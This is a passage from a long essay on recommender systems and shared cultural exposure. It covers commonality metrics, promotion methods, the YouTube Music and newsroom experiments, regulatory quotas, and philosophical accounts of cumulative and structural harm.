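| Four neglected songs for one user, four hits for the other | 0.2 | 0 | 0 |
| The same four hits | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Only a combination of commonality and overlap would identify the first case, in which everyone hears the same neglected songs.

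*Recommenders with a mission* (Vrijenhoek, Möller and colleagues, 2020) proposed a rival metric for news called Fragmentation, which compares the stories recommended to each pair of users. It calculates the overlap between the two lists at every depth, gives more weight to the top, and subtracts the result from 1. A score of 0 means the users get the same stories, and a score of 1 means they have none in common. The metric is still in use. *D-RDW* (2025), for example, applies it to the top 20 items of news recommendations. Comparing every pair of users takes a lot of computation. The 18,711 people in the Last.fm data would require 175 million comparisons.

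Fragmentation also groups individual works. It puts articles about the same event into a "story chain", so two people can read different reports on an election and still count as sharing a story. Commonality groups cultural works in a similar way, but its categories are much looser. Two reports on an election contain many of the same facts, whereas two songs by women may have nothing in common except the sex of the singers. However, Fragmentation doesn't take into account which content people share, so its score would be perfect if everyone got the same four hits.

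Whether people should see some of the same content depends on one's view of democracy. Vrijenhoek and colleagues describe a liberal view, on which citizens know best what they need and may spend their time on entertainment if they like, so high fragmentation is acceptable. Participatory and deliberative views favour a common public sphere and so call for low fragmentation. A critical view also calls for low fragmentation, in order to make marginalised voices heard. Vrijenhoek and colleagues consider none of these views inherently better and leave the choice to media companies. Commonality is closest to the participatory and critical views, so someone committed to the liberal view could accept the metric's mathematics and still have no use for it.

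Some researchers treat overlap between users as a fault in itself. *Do Generative Recommenders Deepen the Information Cocoon?* (2026) also uses the average Jaccard index, but calls a high value "inter-user homogenization" and treats it as a sign of a collective cocoon. *Offline Evaluation Measures of Fairness in Recommender Systems* (2026) describes a fairness measure that compares each item's exposure across all users with a target. This measure can penalise a service for showing everyone the same few items, because the other items get no exposure.

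Commonality doesn't depend on which particular works people hear, which is an advantage. A service can introduce every listener to West African music without giving them all the same two songs, and so divide the exposure among many musicians. But hearing different songs does less to create the kind of common knowledge that the radio drama gave the Mexican villagers. If each listener hears a different Malian singer, they may all learn something about Malian music without having a song in common to talk about or knowing that anyone else has heard any Malian music.

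### Whether hits already do the job

One objection to the commonality metric is that hits already give people common experience. Millions of listeners know the same songs, and a service that wanted more common ground could recommend the charts to everyone. The objection has some force because engineers usually try to reduce popularity bias, and in doing so they may remove one of the few things that a recommender's users share.

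In the first film test, Ferraro and colleagues compared three systems category by category, and a popularity list produced the highest commonality for films by women and films from North Africa. Everyone gets the same popularity list, so a single hit by a woman near the top reaches every user. A random order did best in most of the other categories. BPRMF, the most accurate of the twenty or so systems in the test, generally scored low.

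However, the popularity list did worse overall. Hits provide universality, but they provide diversity only by chance, because the list includes only what many people already choose. If a category has no hits, nobody sees it. Hall argues that the majority needs to learn about experiences it doesn't already know, and a list of the majority's favourites is unlikely to teach it much about them.

A single hit can also raise commonality while introducing people to only one creator. With a patience of 0.9, a film in first place adds about as much familiarity as the films in tenth, eleventh and twelfth place combined. A service could score well on "films by women" by putting the same blockbuster at the top of every list. As in the earlier Last.fm tests, promoting hits can raise women's share of exposure while benefiting few women. A team that cares about women's careers as well as the public's idea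 of film would need to check how many women benefit.

Another weakness of the metric is that random order scores well on it. Random lists spread every category thinly over all users, which raises the product, but few people would keep using a service that chose films at random. The browsing model assumes that users take in every item until they stop, even those that don't interest them, but a real user may scroll past a film without noticing it. Teams therefore need to consider accuracy alongside commonality. Ferraro and colleagues found that mixing promoted works into personalised film lists raised commonality with a gradual loss of accuracy.

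### Nothing outside the metric to check it against

Engineers can check a measure of accuracy against what users later play or whether they renew their subscriptions. Ferraro and colleagues acknowledge that commonality has no such external test, and instead justify it by arguing from public service principles. Diaz describes this as a common problem for measures of whole populations. Nobody can report from experience how well a million lists serve a society, although users can say which of two lists they prefer.

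Public broadcasters collect some evidence of this kind. *Civic Ground Truth in News Recommenders* (2025) describes how the Dutch broadcaster NPO asks thousands of audience members every day about the public value of what they have watched, and uses their answers as a weight in its recommender. In *Public Service Algorithm* (2025), Mel and Noir at the European Broadcasting Union asked experienced editors and several language models to rate news articles for diversity, depth, attention to the future and relevance across borders. The match between the models' ratings and the editors' was promising. Both methods rate items one at a time, so neither can show whether the whole audience has become familiar with anything. A closer check on commonality would be to ask a cross-section of users, including those who have never shown an interest in a category, what they know about it.

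The metric also doesn't account for time. The argument for it is that recommendations have cumulative effects over years, but it scores one list per user at one moment. Ferraro and colleagues suggest tracking commonality over time. Repeating the calculation each month would not be enough, because a service could score equally high every time by promoting the same ten West African films, which most users would have met in the first month.

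## Delivering shared exposure: ranking, editors, interfaces and public rules

To show everyone neglected work, a service has to give that work some of the recommendation slots it now fills according to each user's taste. The ranking software is the easiest part to change. Someone also has to choose the work, the catalogue has to contain it, and listeners may need to know that other people are hearing it too. Governments in Europe and Canada have begun to regulate some of this, mainly to protect national or French-language work.

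### Mixing promoted work into a personal list

Ferraro and colleagues tested a method called interleaved promotion, which rearranges the output of an ordinary recommender. From a user's personal list, ranked by predicted taste, the program picks out the films in each promoted category, such as films by women or films from West Africa, and keeps them in the same order. It then builds a single promoted list in rounds, taking the next highest-ranked film from each category in turn. A film that belongs to two categories takes both categories' turns in that round.

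The program fills the final list one place at a time, taking the next item from the personal list with probability *p* and otherwise from the promoted list. If *p* is 1, the user gets the ordinary recommendations, and if *p* is 0, she gets only promoted work.

A rough calculation shows what is at stake in the choice of *p*. Suppose users browse with a patience of 0.9, as in the earlier model, and so see ten items on average. Suppose they play 30% of the personal picks they see and 10% of the promoted ones. The share of users who stop before seeing any promoted item is then:

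share who see none = *p*(1 − γ) / (1 − γ*p*)

| Chance of a personal pick (*p*) | Promoted items seen, on average | Users who see none | Plays per user | Loss of plays |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 100% | 3.0 | 0% |
| 0.9 | 1 | 47% | 2.8 | 7% |
| 0.8 | 2 | 29% | 2.6 | 13% |
| 0.5 | 5 | 9% | 2.0 | 33% |
| 0 | 10 | 0% | 1.0 | 67% |

With *p* at 0.8, the service loses 13% of its plays, and 29% of users still see no promoted items on a single visit. Some of them leave after one or two items, but others stay longer and happen to be shown none. Fixing the promoted items in second and seventh place in every ten would work better. The service would give up the same number of places, and only the 10% of users who stop after the first item would see none.

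The number of categories matters too. Ferraro and colleagues promoted sixteen categories of film. With *p* at 0.8, about one user in 1,000 would reach the first film from the sixteenth category if every film belonged to only one category and the program always took the categories in the same order. In practice, categories overlap. For example, a Senegalese woman's film in Wolof would count towards three. A service could also change the order between visits.

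When Ferraro and colleagues applied the method to several film recommenders, the more accurate ones mostly remained more accurate at any given level of commonality. A team could therefore choose its most accurate system and then add promotion. A few of the less accurate systems overtook others once promotion began, which the researchers take as a sign that those systems had been under-exposing promoted films. The loss of accuracy may also look worse in such tests than it would be in use, because tests based on stored ratings cannot count films that a user would have enjoyed but never came across.

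Because the promoted list follows each user's predicted taste, two users will often get different West African films. This is enough for commonality, which counts categories, not individual titles. A service that wanted users to get the same films would need someone to choose them.

### What happened on YouTube Music

The film tests never retrained the recommender on people's reactions to the promoted films. A live service does this constantly, and the effect can be large. *Breaking the Loop* (Ranganathan, Moore and colleagues, 2026) compared six ways of getting people to play more new and unfamiliar music from the YouTube Music homepage. Each test ran for two weeks with millions of daily visitors. New music meant songs and albums no more than seven days old, and unfamiliar music meant anything the user had never played on the platform.

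The table gives the statistically significant changes in engagement.

| Change to the system | New releases, one-day measure | New releases, seven-day measure | Unfamiliar music | Whole homepage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raise the scores of recent releases | None | None | None | −0.28% |
| Spread the list across release dates | None | None | None | None |
| Give recent days more weight in training | None | None | +0.91% | None |
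| Correct for position on the page | None | −3.39% | +4.70% | None |
| Raise the scores of items the model is unsure about | +7.75% | +3.30% | None | None |
| Give such items more weight in training | +4.33% | None | −1.46% | −0.40% |

The tests show how a working system reacts when engineers push unfamiliar items into it, but none of these changes was meant to create shared exposure. A new album by a superstar counts as a new release, and an average gain of 4.70% could come from a minority of adventurous listeners.

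The simplest change, giving recent releases a higher score, worked for a few days. The homepage showed many more of them, but people didn't click on them enough. Other parts of the system demoted items that people had seen and ignored, and the model learned from the same data. Exposure soon returned to about its old level. Women's gains lasted in the earlier simulations that moved men down the list, but the simulated listeners played everything in their top ten, which real listeners don't do.

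Interleaved promotion also acts at the end of the ranking process, but it has the advantage of reserving a place instead of raising a score. If people ignore a promoted song, its predicted appeal falls and another promoted song takes the place. The place can still be lost if a later step removes items that people have ignored, as one does on the YouTube Music homepage. To prevent this, a service would have to exempt the reserved places from that step and accept the lost clicks for as long as the policy lasted.

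Ranganathan and colleagues conclude more generally that continuously trained systems neutralise changes made at the final stage, but their own results are mixed. Raising the scores of items the model was unsure about was also a final-stage change, and it produced the largest gains for new releases. However, the one-day measure still rose by 5.32% when they added the uncertainty estimate to the model without using it for ranking. They can't fully explain this rise, but it means that less of the gain can be attributed to the higher scores.

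Correcting for position produced the most encouraging result for obscure music. People click on items at the top of a page partly because of their position. A small extra network learned to estimate this effect during training, and the service then left the estimate out when ranking. The least-shown fifth of items appeared 9.2% more often, and overall use of the homepage did not measurably fall. The correction also changed the range of the model's scores, so engineers had to readjust the components that used them.

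It also reduced engagement with new releases, many of which had benefited from their artists' existing popularity. Helping one kind of overlooked music can therefore hurt another, so a service that promoted women, African musicians and beginners would need to check the effect on each group separately. None of these tests recorded artists' gender or country.

### Editors and the people who check them

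Any promotion scheme depends on its categories. A program that finds and promotes groups with little exposure might choose recordings of vacuum cleaners. Ferraro and colleagues want human editors to choose, and to look for both diversity of content, including the less familiar styles within a genre, and diversity of source, meaning who made the work and where. New sources often bring new content, but a label can also sign a woman to make the same kind of record as the men it has signed.

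In this scheme an editor answers to a value community, people who share a cultural interest and whose judgements inform and check the editor's choices. For Malian music, the community might include musicians, promoters, critics and devoted listeners. They would disagree about which artists matter and where the category ends, and their views would change. The editor follows these arguments, adjusts the category, checks how well the recommender is spreading it, and adjusts again, whereas a traditional gatekeeper relies mainly on personal expertise.

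The proposal doesn't include a procedure for deciding who belongs to the community or what happens when its members reject an editor's choice. This could matter a great deal, because European fans of Malian music might favour the guitar bands that tour Europe, while listeners in Bamako might want rappers. Ferraro and colleagues stood in for the editors in their own experiments, so they did not test whether a community could keep an editor in check.

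*Civic Ground Truth in News Recommenders* proposes another approach, a nationally representative survey in which Australians would rate news stories for both personal interest and public interest. Software would then extend the ratings to similar stories. Unlike the Dutch broadcaster NPO's survey, which asks people about programmes they have already watched, this one would include people who had avoided a subject altogether.

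A survey has a stronger democratic mandate than a group of enthusiasts, but most respondents would know little about Malian music. They might also give low ratings to the work that, on Stuart Hall's argument, the majority needs to know better. The Australian proposal is meant to protect minority views by keeping several profiles of civic priorities instead of one average. A music service might let the public decide how much space to reserve and value communities decide what goes in it.

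### Whether promotion is paternalistic

One objection to promotion is that editors would be deciding what is good for people who only wanted to hear some music. Defenders reply that no list is neutral. A commercial recommender already selects what people hear, usually to keep them listening or subscribing, and people's tastes develop partly in response to those selections. Editors can also promote inventive work within popular genres rather than replace pop with opera.

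The reply shows that somebody has to choose, but not that editors should. A personal recommender at least responds to what its user has played. An editor who promotes a film because society would benefit from more people seeing it is using viewers' attention for a purpose they may not share. People who hold the liberal view described earlier, that citizens know best what they need, have good reason to object.

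The strength of the objection depends on how much of the list the editors control and how easily users can ignore their choices. One promoted song in ten is a smaller imposition than an evening of ordinary radio, where a stranger chooses everything. Editorial promotion also has practical limits. *Civic Ground Truth in News Recommenders* cites an experiment with news recommenders designed to promote minority voices and more activating styles of writing. Some versions had only a limited effect on users, and audiences had little interest in the more extreme ones.

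An opt-out would answer much of the objection, but it conflicts with the goal of reaching everyone. Suppose every user's familiarity with West African music is 0.1, and then 5% of users turn promotion off and their familiarity drops to 0.01. Average familiarity falls by 4.5%, but the geometric mean, which ranks systems in the same order as commonality, falls by 11%. A team under pressure to raise its commonality score would therefore have a reason to hide the switch. Reporting the opt-out rate separately and calculating the score for everyone else could remove that incentive.

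### Whether categories fix people's identities

A second objection is that categories such as "women" or "African" treat varied groups of people as if their members shared some essential quality, which critics call essentialism. A Nigerian producer of electronic music may object to appearing under "African music" when a German producer of similar music appears under "electronic". A non-binary musician may fit none of the available gender labels.

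Ferraro and colleagues apply the objection to existing fairness metrics, which use fixed definitions of groups. They again turn to the value community, whose members can challenge and redraw a category as their understanding changes. This helps with outdated or careless labels, but the basic difficulty remains because the software must always treat a song as either in the category or out of it.

Keeping the category hidden from viewers would help. A service can use "films by women" to decide what to promote without presenting any film as a woman's film, so the director gets an audience without the label. Viewers can still see who made the film, and those who come across many films by women may change their idea of who directs. But hidden categories are harder for the public to scrutinise, so a service that uses them should publish a list of them.

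### Editors and algorithms in newsrooms

News organisations have more experience than music services of dividing a page between editors and software. *Controlled Personalization in Legacy Media Online Services* (Holzleitner, Leitner and colleagues, 2026) describes how Aftenposten, a commercial Norwegian newspaper, does this. Editors place the first four articles on the front page by hand, along with three or four others further down. Software fills the rest, up to 90% of the page, but can choose only from a pool that the editors have approved. The editors' rules also guarantee a minimum number of some types of article, such as opinion pieces.

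The four articles at the top provide shared exposure without any special algorithm. If readers had a patience of 0.9, meaning a 90% chance of continuing from each article to the next, 73% of them would reach the fourth. A music service could likewise open its homepage with a few works that editors chose for everyone and put personal recommendations below.

In a 34-day test with about 58,000 subscribers, Aftenposten compared its usual ranking with one that based 20% of each article's score on predicted personal taste and the rest on popularity, recency and past performance. Readers of the personalised page clicked on a larger share of the articles they saw, read a wider variety, and concentrated less on the most popular ones. Aftenposten then adopted the new ranking.

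The personalised group had a higher click rate mostly because its readers scrolled past fewer articles. Among the articles that software had placed, the personalised group made about 339,000 clicks and the other group about 336,000. The personalised group saw 563,000 articles, while the other group saw 641,000. Readers in the personalised group found what they wanted sooner, which is a success for a newspaper, but people who scroll less also have fewer chances to come across something they weren't looking for.

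Personalisation unsurprisingly reduced the concentration on popular articles, since half of the old ranking score came from popularity. The Spotify podcast experiment had a similar result when personal recommendations replaced a popularity list. These results don't mean that personalisation would spread attention more widely than a page designed to do so.

Public broadcasters have gone further by building public value into the ranking. *Civic Ground Truth in News Recommenders* describes how journalists at Swedish Radio label each of their stories with the public service goals it serves, and the recommender uses these labels. NPO, as described earlier, uses audience ratings instead. The paper reports no results for either system. Journalists' labels draw on expert knowledge, but journalists may rate their own work generously, especially if a good rating brings more readers.

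The BBC has developed its own recommenders, and its radio stations offer an older precedent for promoting unfamiliar work. In the late 1990s, managers at its pop station, Radio 1, asked why a public broadcaster should play pop when commercial stations already did. They decided that the station should lead with new music and support British artists whom commercial stations would not risk playing. That policy gave all listeners the same unfamiliar songs at the same time, which a personalised app does not do by default.

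### Letting people know that others are listening

Suppose a service adds the same Malian song to a million playlists, each labelled as made for the individual listener. The listeners then share the song without knowing it. The service still gets full credit on the commonality metric, a limitation the metric's designers acknowledge.

The Mexican radio experiment suggests that norms depend on common knowledge. A service that wants its promoted songs to work more like the broadcast could put them on a shelf that looks the same for everyone, show how many people in the listener's city have heard them, or give listeners somewhere to discuss them. Playing a song at a fixed hour each week would come closest to radio.

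A small label may not be enough to make readers feel part of an audience. Holzleitner and colleagues describe a 2017 test on Blendle, a Dutch news platform, which added explanations to its recommendations. Users had said in an earlier survey that they wanted explanations, but people did not open articles more often during the 24-day test. The researchers suspected that the explanations were too hard to notice. This is only indirect evidence, because the explanations were about why a reader had received an article, and the researchers did not measure whether readers felt part of an audience.

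A visible shared shelf is also easier to skip than a song in the middle of a playlist, so a service may have to choose between reaching the most people and letting listeners know that others heard the same song. It could do both by placing a song in personal playlists for a week and then announcing that two million people have heard it.

### What the catalogue leaves out

A ranking method can only recommend songs that the service has. The large music services fill their catalogues mainly through licensing agreements, in which the biggest record companies have the most bargaining power. Music from small labels and musicians outside the main markets is more likely to be missing, or to have descriptions too poor for a recommender to use. Licence fees can also affect ranking, since a service may earn more when people play tracks that cost it less to license.

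The commonality metric can't detect a gap of this kind, and its score could even rise because of one. As shown earlier, a category of 20 films can't score above 0.44 when users have a patience of 0.9. If the service deleted 19 of them and put the remaining film at the top of every list, every user's familiarity would rise to 1. The metric works for comparing two recommenders with the same catalogue. To compare one year with the next, an auditor would have to keep the category's size fixed or report it alongside the score.

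Public institutions can add to what is available. In the 2000s, the BBC, the British Film Institute, Channel 4 and the Open University set up the Creative Archive, which released some of their film and sound recordings under a shared licence for non-commercial use. A similar collection today might hold recordings that no company finds worth licensing. For people to hear them, the recordings would still need good descriptions and a place in the services people already use.

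### Listeners who act together

Users can try to change what others are shown without waiting for a service to change its policy. *Can Users Fix Algorithms?* (Fedorova, Kitch and Podimata, 2025) reports a survey of 100 users, 32 of whom had deliberately interacted with content, or avoided it, to influence what other people saw. On TikTok, readers have organised campaigns to boost books by marginalised authors.

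Musicians' fans could do something similar. Baumann and Mendler-Dünner (2024), in *Algorithmic Collective Action in Recommender Systems*, tested how far a group of fans could promote a new song by adding it once to each of their playlists. They used a model that Deezer had developed to suggest songs for a playlist, and trained it on 980,000 playlists from Spotify. They measured the result as:

amplification = share of other playlists for which the model suggests the song / share of playlists that the fans changed

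The song's position in the playlist mattered greatly. Small groups achieved almost nothing by adding the song at a random point, but did much better by putting it directly after the rarest song in each playlist. The model has few examples of what follows a rare song, so one new example can have a large effect. Larger groups did better by putting the new song just before a popular one, so that many members reinforced the same pattern.

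With the rare-song method, groups with as few as 60 playlists could achieve an amplification of up to 25. Because 60 playlists are only 0.006% of the total, the model would still suggest the song for only about one playlist in 650. With 20,000 playlists, the amplification was about 10, which would put the song among the suggestions for a fifth of all playlists. That begins to look like shared exposure, although the measure counts suggestions at any position and doesn't show whether anyone played the song.

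The campaign did little damage to other recommendations, and the displaced songs came from artists at every level of popularity. But Baumann and Mendler-Dünner warn that popular artists could use the same method, and they have far more fans to recruit. A service might also treat coordinated changes as manipulation and block them. The test used playlists from 2010 to 2017 rather than a live service, so it didn't show how a company would respond.

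Fedorova and colleagues studied a different kind of campaign, in which mainstream readers help a minority whose tastes the system has failed to learn. Recommenders often simplify their data by keeping only the strongest patterns, which can discard a small group's preferences. If enough mainstream readers show an interest in a niche book, the pattern becomes strong enough to be kept. If they show too much interest, however, the system will treat them as niche readers and their own recommendations will get worse.

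The researchers simulated this with Goodreads data and a recommender based on a small language model. Four-fifths of the readers who mainly liked the 30 most popular books each added one of ten niche books to their shelves, along with older books by some of the same authors. Recommendations improved considerably for readers who wanted the niche books, with little effect on overall accuracy. But few real campaigns could recruit such a large share of mainstream readers. The main beneficiaries were people who already liked niche books, so the campaign made personalisation fairer without making the books widely shared among readers.

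### Whether quotas change what people see

Laws can require services to do what they won't do voluntarily. The European Union's Audiovisual Media Services Directive, as revised in 2018, requires video-on-demand services to devote at least 30% of their catalogues to European works and to give those works prominence. Countries can exempt services with a low turnover or a small audience. The rules don't apply to music streaming. Another revision is due, but a vice-president of the European Commission announced on 23 November 2026 that it would not come until the first quarter of 2027 (Satellifacts, *Directive SMA*, 2026).

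A quota for the catalogue does not guarantee the same share of exposure. In the MovieLens example, women directed 10% of the films but got about 5% of the exposure. If European works did equally badly, they would make up only 15% of what users saw in a catalogue that was 30% European. A service can also meet the quota without buying anything that people want to watch. A service with 2,000 European titles out of 10,000 could reach 30% by adding 1,429 European titles, including cheap old ones, or by deleting 3,334 non-European titles.

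The duty of prominence is meant to deal with this and comes closer to a rule about exposure. The directive's introductory text suggests several ways to comply, including a section for European works that users can reach from the homepage, a search option, and banners. A separate section is easy for a regulator to check, but people who never open it will see no more European work than before. A service with personalised homepages could also show a row of European films only to people who already watch them and report a respectable average, as in the earlier example of System A, where 20 users got only women and 80 got none.

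A rule for shared exposure would have to set a minimum for each user, such as one European work on everybody's first screen. Regulators could check this by sampling accounts or by requiring services to report how many users saw none. The rule would be more intrusive than a catalogue quota, and services would probably object that it forces them to make worse recommendations. The YouTube Music tests suggest that the loss could be small if the change is small, but they did not test a compulsory rule.

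Canada's Online Streaming Act of 2023 extends broadcasting law to online music and video services and aims to have them clearly promote and recommend Canadian programming in English, French and Indigenous languages. The broadcasting regulator can set conditions on how services present programmes and make Canadian ones easy to discover, but it can't order a company to use a particular algorithm. Engineers can therefore find the least costly method, and the regulator has to judge the services by their results.

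Quebec's discoverability law, introduced as Bill 109 in May 2025, aims to make work originally created in French easier to find on music and video platforms and on connected televisions. It leaves much of the detail, including any required proportions, to government regulations. In all three places, the effect on what people see depends on how the authorities define success. A requirement that French songs be easy to find would satisfy listeners who are already looking for them, but it might do nothing for those who never search for French music.

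### Whether national protection helps minorities

Protecting national culture can help a minority whose work counts as national, but it may not. A film by a Black French director counts towards the European quota, but a service could fill the whole quota with British costume dramas. These also count because the directive's definition of a European work covers works from countries outside the EU that have joined the Council of Europe's television convention. The definition is under discussion. In June 2026 a committee of the French National Assembly voted on one resolution about the directive and another about revising what counts as a European work (Burnod, 2026, *Assemblée nationale / Directive SMA*).

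A European quota may protect European film from Hollywood largely at the expense of work from Africa, Asia and elsewhere outside the West. A wholly Senegalese film doesn't count towards the quota, so it competes for the remaining 70% of the catalogue. Suppose the service in the earlier example had 7,000 American titles and 1,000 from elsewhere outside Europe. If it met the quota by deleting its 3,333 least-watched non-European titles, it might remove nearly all of those 1,000 and still have most of its American ones.

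A language rule that covers all work in French can help a Haitian or Senegalese singer who records in French, but not an Inuit singer in northern Quebec who records in Inuktitut. Canada's federal law is broader, since it refers to Indigenous languages and makes serving Black and other racialised communities an aim of the broadcasting system. Its aims apply to the system as a whole, however, so a streaming service could promote plenty of Canadian music without promoting much by Black Canadians.

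National quotas may also address a problem that some countries don't have. In the Deezer tests by Matrosova and colleagues, standard recommenders in France, Germany and Brazil suggested a larger share of local music than people already played. Promoting French music more in France would add to this bias and take listeners' attention from other music.

Governments could set separate minimums for minority and non-Western work, much as the commonality metric scores each category separately. Minimums based on country of origin would be fairly simple to set, despite the disputes over labels. It would be much harder to set them by race, because services would need to record information that many creators have never given and some would not want to give.

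## Responsibility and law when no single user is wronged

A listener who gets ten songs she enjoys, all by men, has little reason to complain, since nobody owed her a song by a woman and tomorrow's list may include one. But if millions of such lists lead the public to think of music as men's work, the lists together may be a wrong even though no single list was. Philosophers have studied many cases in which small acts add up to a large harm, but those acts usually come from many separate people, whereas with a recommender one company makes millions of the choices. Most law deals with harm to identifiable people, although the European Union now requires the largest platforms to assess some risks to society as a whole.

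### Acts that each make almost no difference

In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), the philosopher Derek Parfit imagined a thousand torturers with a thousand victims. Each victim starts the day in mild pain, attached to a machine with a dial. In one version, each torturer turns one victim's dial a thousand times. The victim cannot feel the effect of any single turn, but by evening he is in agony. In the other version, each torturer turns every victim's dial once. The victims suffer just as much, but no torturer has made anyone's pain noticeably worse. The New Statesman presents the case as a puzzle about actions with imperceptible effects.

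Parfit thought the torturers' excuse relied on mistakes in "moral mathematics". One mistake is to judge an act only by its own effects and ignore what a group of people do together. Another is to assume that effects nobody can perceive can't make an act wrong. People also make a mistake if they ignore tiny chances when an act may affect a great many people or be repeated many times.

In a rough draft, *What We Together Do*, Parfit (1988) took back part of this view. He now believed that we never need to appeal to the effects of what we do together, because the effects of each person's own act are enough to explain what is wrong with it.

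That dispute matters a great deal for crowds but much less for a recommender. A company that runs one is like the torturer who turns a single dial a thousand times and can't defend himself by saying that no single turn hurt. The decision to launch a ranking rule is one act that determines millions of lists, and its effects can be large even without counting what other companies do.

Parfit's point about tiny chances also applies. In the earlier illustration, a skew in recommended guitarists could lead tens of thousands of parents to steer their daughters towards another instrument, even though each of the ten million listeners had less than a 1% chance of being one of those parents. A company that considered listeners one at a time might conclude that its lists had no effect on anyone.

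In *Parfit and Mistakes in Moral Mathematics*, Shrader-Frechette (1987) discusses the Chernobyl explosion and the Bhopal gas leak. These disasters killed some people, made others ill, and did slight harm to many more, who supposedly couldn't perceive it. These cases are closer to recommendation than the thousand torturers are, because in each case a single plant caused many slight harms.

But radiation and torture do their victims no good, whereas a listener usually enjoys her songs. People also agree that agony is bad, but they disagree about whether a change in the public's idea of music is bad enough to outweigh millions of small pleasures. Parfit's argument therefore rules out the excuse that each list made no difference, but it doesn't establish that the total effect is harmful.

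### Slights with no obvious perpetrator

Philosophers who write about microaggressions face a similar problem. A microaggression is a minor slight, such as a remark or gesture, that contributes to the oppression of a social group. Chester Pierce coined the term for slights that Black Americans experience every day. Someone who hears "Where are you really from?" once may shrug it off, but hearing it every week can do real damage. Each speaker contributes very little and may mean no harm, so it is hard to say what each is to blame for.

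Christina Friedlaender argues that each person who contributes to a cumulative harm has a responsibility to respond to it. The usual answer is to blame every speaker for a share of the damage, which Friedlaender considers inadequate when people act unconsciously and the harm comes from the whole pattern.

Regina Rini's account of microaggressions depends on the target's experience of ambiguity. If two people hear the same remark and only one is left wondering whether it was prejudiced, only that person has suffered a microaggression. Rini also discusses "environmental" microaggressions, which have no particular perpetrator. An example might be a lecture hall whose portraits are all of white men.

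A girl learning the guitar who sees only men in her recommendations is in a similar position to a student in that hall. She can't tell whether the list reflects prejudice, her own listening history or chance, so Rini's account fits her well. It fits badly for a musician whom the service never recommends, because she is absent from the lists and so receives no slight. Listeners who never wonder about their lists don't suffer microaggressions either, although their beliefs may change the most.

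*Microaggressions as Negligence* treats most microaggressions as failures to take enough care. It sets environmental microaggressions aside because there is no individual whose conduct could be corrected. Portraits, for example, may accumulate over a century under many different principals. But a recommender is operated by a company that can change its ranking rule this week.

Negligence is therefore a promising way to think about a recommender. A company that knows which artists are women can use its logs to measure how much exposure it gives them, and it can test how much it would lose by correcting a skew. The YouTube Music experiments suggest that it would lose very little with some corrections. A company that never checks for a skew could be careless even if nobody there is prejudiced. But carelessness is only wrong if the company has a duty to take care. Most people would accept that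 it has some duty to treat musicians fairly, but a duty to protect the public's idea of who makes music is more controversial.

### Shared responsibility and the power of one company

In *Responsibility and Global Justice* (2005), the political philosopher Iris Marion Young gives an account of harms that nobody directs. She describes structural injustice as a situation in which many people's combined actions systematically threaten large groups with domination or deprive them of the means to develop and use their abilities. The same processes give other people power or abundance. Most of those involved are following accepted rules and pursuing ordinary goals.

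Young's main example is the clothing industry. The American retailer J.C. Penney bought clothes made in the Philippines through an American importer. The importer used a Philippine exporter, which hired a contractor, which used many small factories. Some of the work went to people sewing at home. The retailer had more than 2,000 suppliers in over 80 countries. A factory owner could blame competition for low wages, and a shopper could say she had nothing to do with the factory.

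Young distinguishes two kinds of responsibility. Liability applies to an agent who caused a harm voluntarily and with adequate knowledge, and a corporation can count as a single agent. Responsibility from social connection applies to everyone whose actions contribute to an unjust structure. It is a duty to join with others to change the structure, not blame for the past, and people with more power to influence the structure have more of it. Victims share this responsibility too, because they have the strongest interest in change and often know the most about what is wrong.

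The music industry also has a long chain of participants, including labels, radio stations, playlist editors and audiences. But a streaming service has far more control over its recommendations than any one company in Young's example has over sewing. Treating it as one participant among millions would understate its responsibility.

The kind of responsibility depends partly on whether the system adds a skew or passes on an existing one. In the MovieLens example, the recommender gave films directed by women a smaller share of exposure than their share of users' past choices. If a company's own recommender did this, the company would have caused the loss of exposure and could be liable for it. It might plead ignorance if it had never recorded directors' gender, but that excuse is weak if it could easily have checked.

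In the Last.fm test, by contrast, the artist recommendations almost exactly reproduced women's share of past listening. Under a liability model there is little to object to here, because wrongs are judged as departures from normal conditions. Under Young's other model, those conditions are themselves open to question. If women's low share of listening came partly from unfair treatment by labels and radio stations, a service that kept reproducing it would share responsibility for changing it.

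Not every skew meets Young's definition of structural injustice. Losing a few points of exposure may not deprive working musicians of the means to use their abilities. Systems that leave out almost all the music of some regions are a more plausible case.

Young acknowledges that the model doesn't settle how much each participant must do, and that nobody can work to reform every unjust structure. This vagueness is tolerable for a listener, who can reasonably spend her limited time on another injustice. It is a serious weakness for a company, because a streaming service could accept its share of responsibility, pay for a training scheme for women producers, and leave its ranking unchanged.

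### Whether the system only reflects demand

A company's most natural defence is that its recommender follows people's choices in music. The tests on books and music showed that this is often nearly true. But it is false when the algorithm adds its own bias, and misleading when earlier recommendations helped create the demand. For example, a company could remove the bias after it had helped shift people's tastes, then truthfully say that it was matching what they now like.

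Perfect accuracy alone does not make a recommender blameless. Young argues that people reproduce structural injustice largely by following normal practice, so a practice is not justified just because it is normal. But critics still have to show that the imbalance in past listening is unjust. Men's dominance of rap could come from exclusion, taste or both, and no listener has a duty to like more women rappers.

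The defence works better for listeners than for companies. A listener may choose songs for any reason she likes, and her choice affects few other people. A company decides what millions will see first and profits from the result. In other industries, customers' preferences don't excuse discrimination. A restaurant, for example, can't refuse to hire Black waiters because some diners prefer white ones.

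Recommendation differs from hiring waiters because satisfying people's taste in music is the point of the service. A company that offers a jazz fan more jazz is not giving in to prejudice. This defence is much weaker if people like songs less once they learn who made them, or if they would enjoy music that the service never offers. A company can't distinguish these cases from ordinary taste using listening logs alone.

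### Claims that need a victim

Suppose a singer suspects that a music service recommends women less than men. In a typical European discrimination case, she would have to show that the service treated her worse than a man in a comparable position, or that an apparently neutral rule put women at a particular disadvantage. She would need figures for other artists, which the company holds. She would also have trouble identifying what she had lost, because no musician is entitled to a place in anyone's playlist.

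A listener would have an even weaker case, because she received a list that suited her and her complaint would be about the society she lives in. The EU directive against sex discrimination in goods and services also excludes media content, so she would have to argue that a recommendation doesn't count as media content.

Smuha identifies several obstacles besides the difficulty of noticing the harm and the small size of each loss. A user may have agreed to personalisation because she likes the results, and her consent can weaken a challenge that someone else brings on her behalf. Smuha calls this the egocentrism problem. Societal harm also tends to appear long after the practice that caused it, which makes the cause harder to prove.

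The last obstacle is that many people and organisations may have contributed to the harm. Different suppliers may have built parts of the system, different employees may have decided how to use it, and many companies may use similar systems. If five music services each have a slight skew, it may be impossible to show which of them changed the public's idea of music. Each company can say that the other four would have produced much the same result without it.

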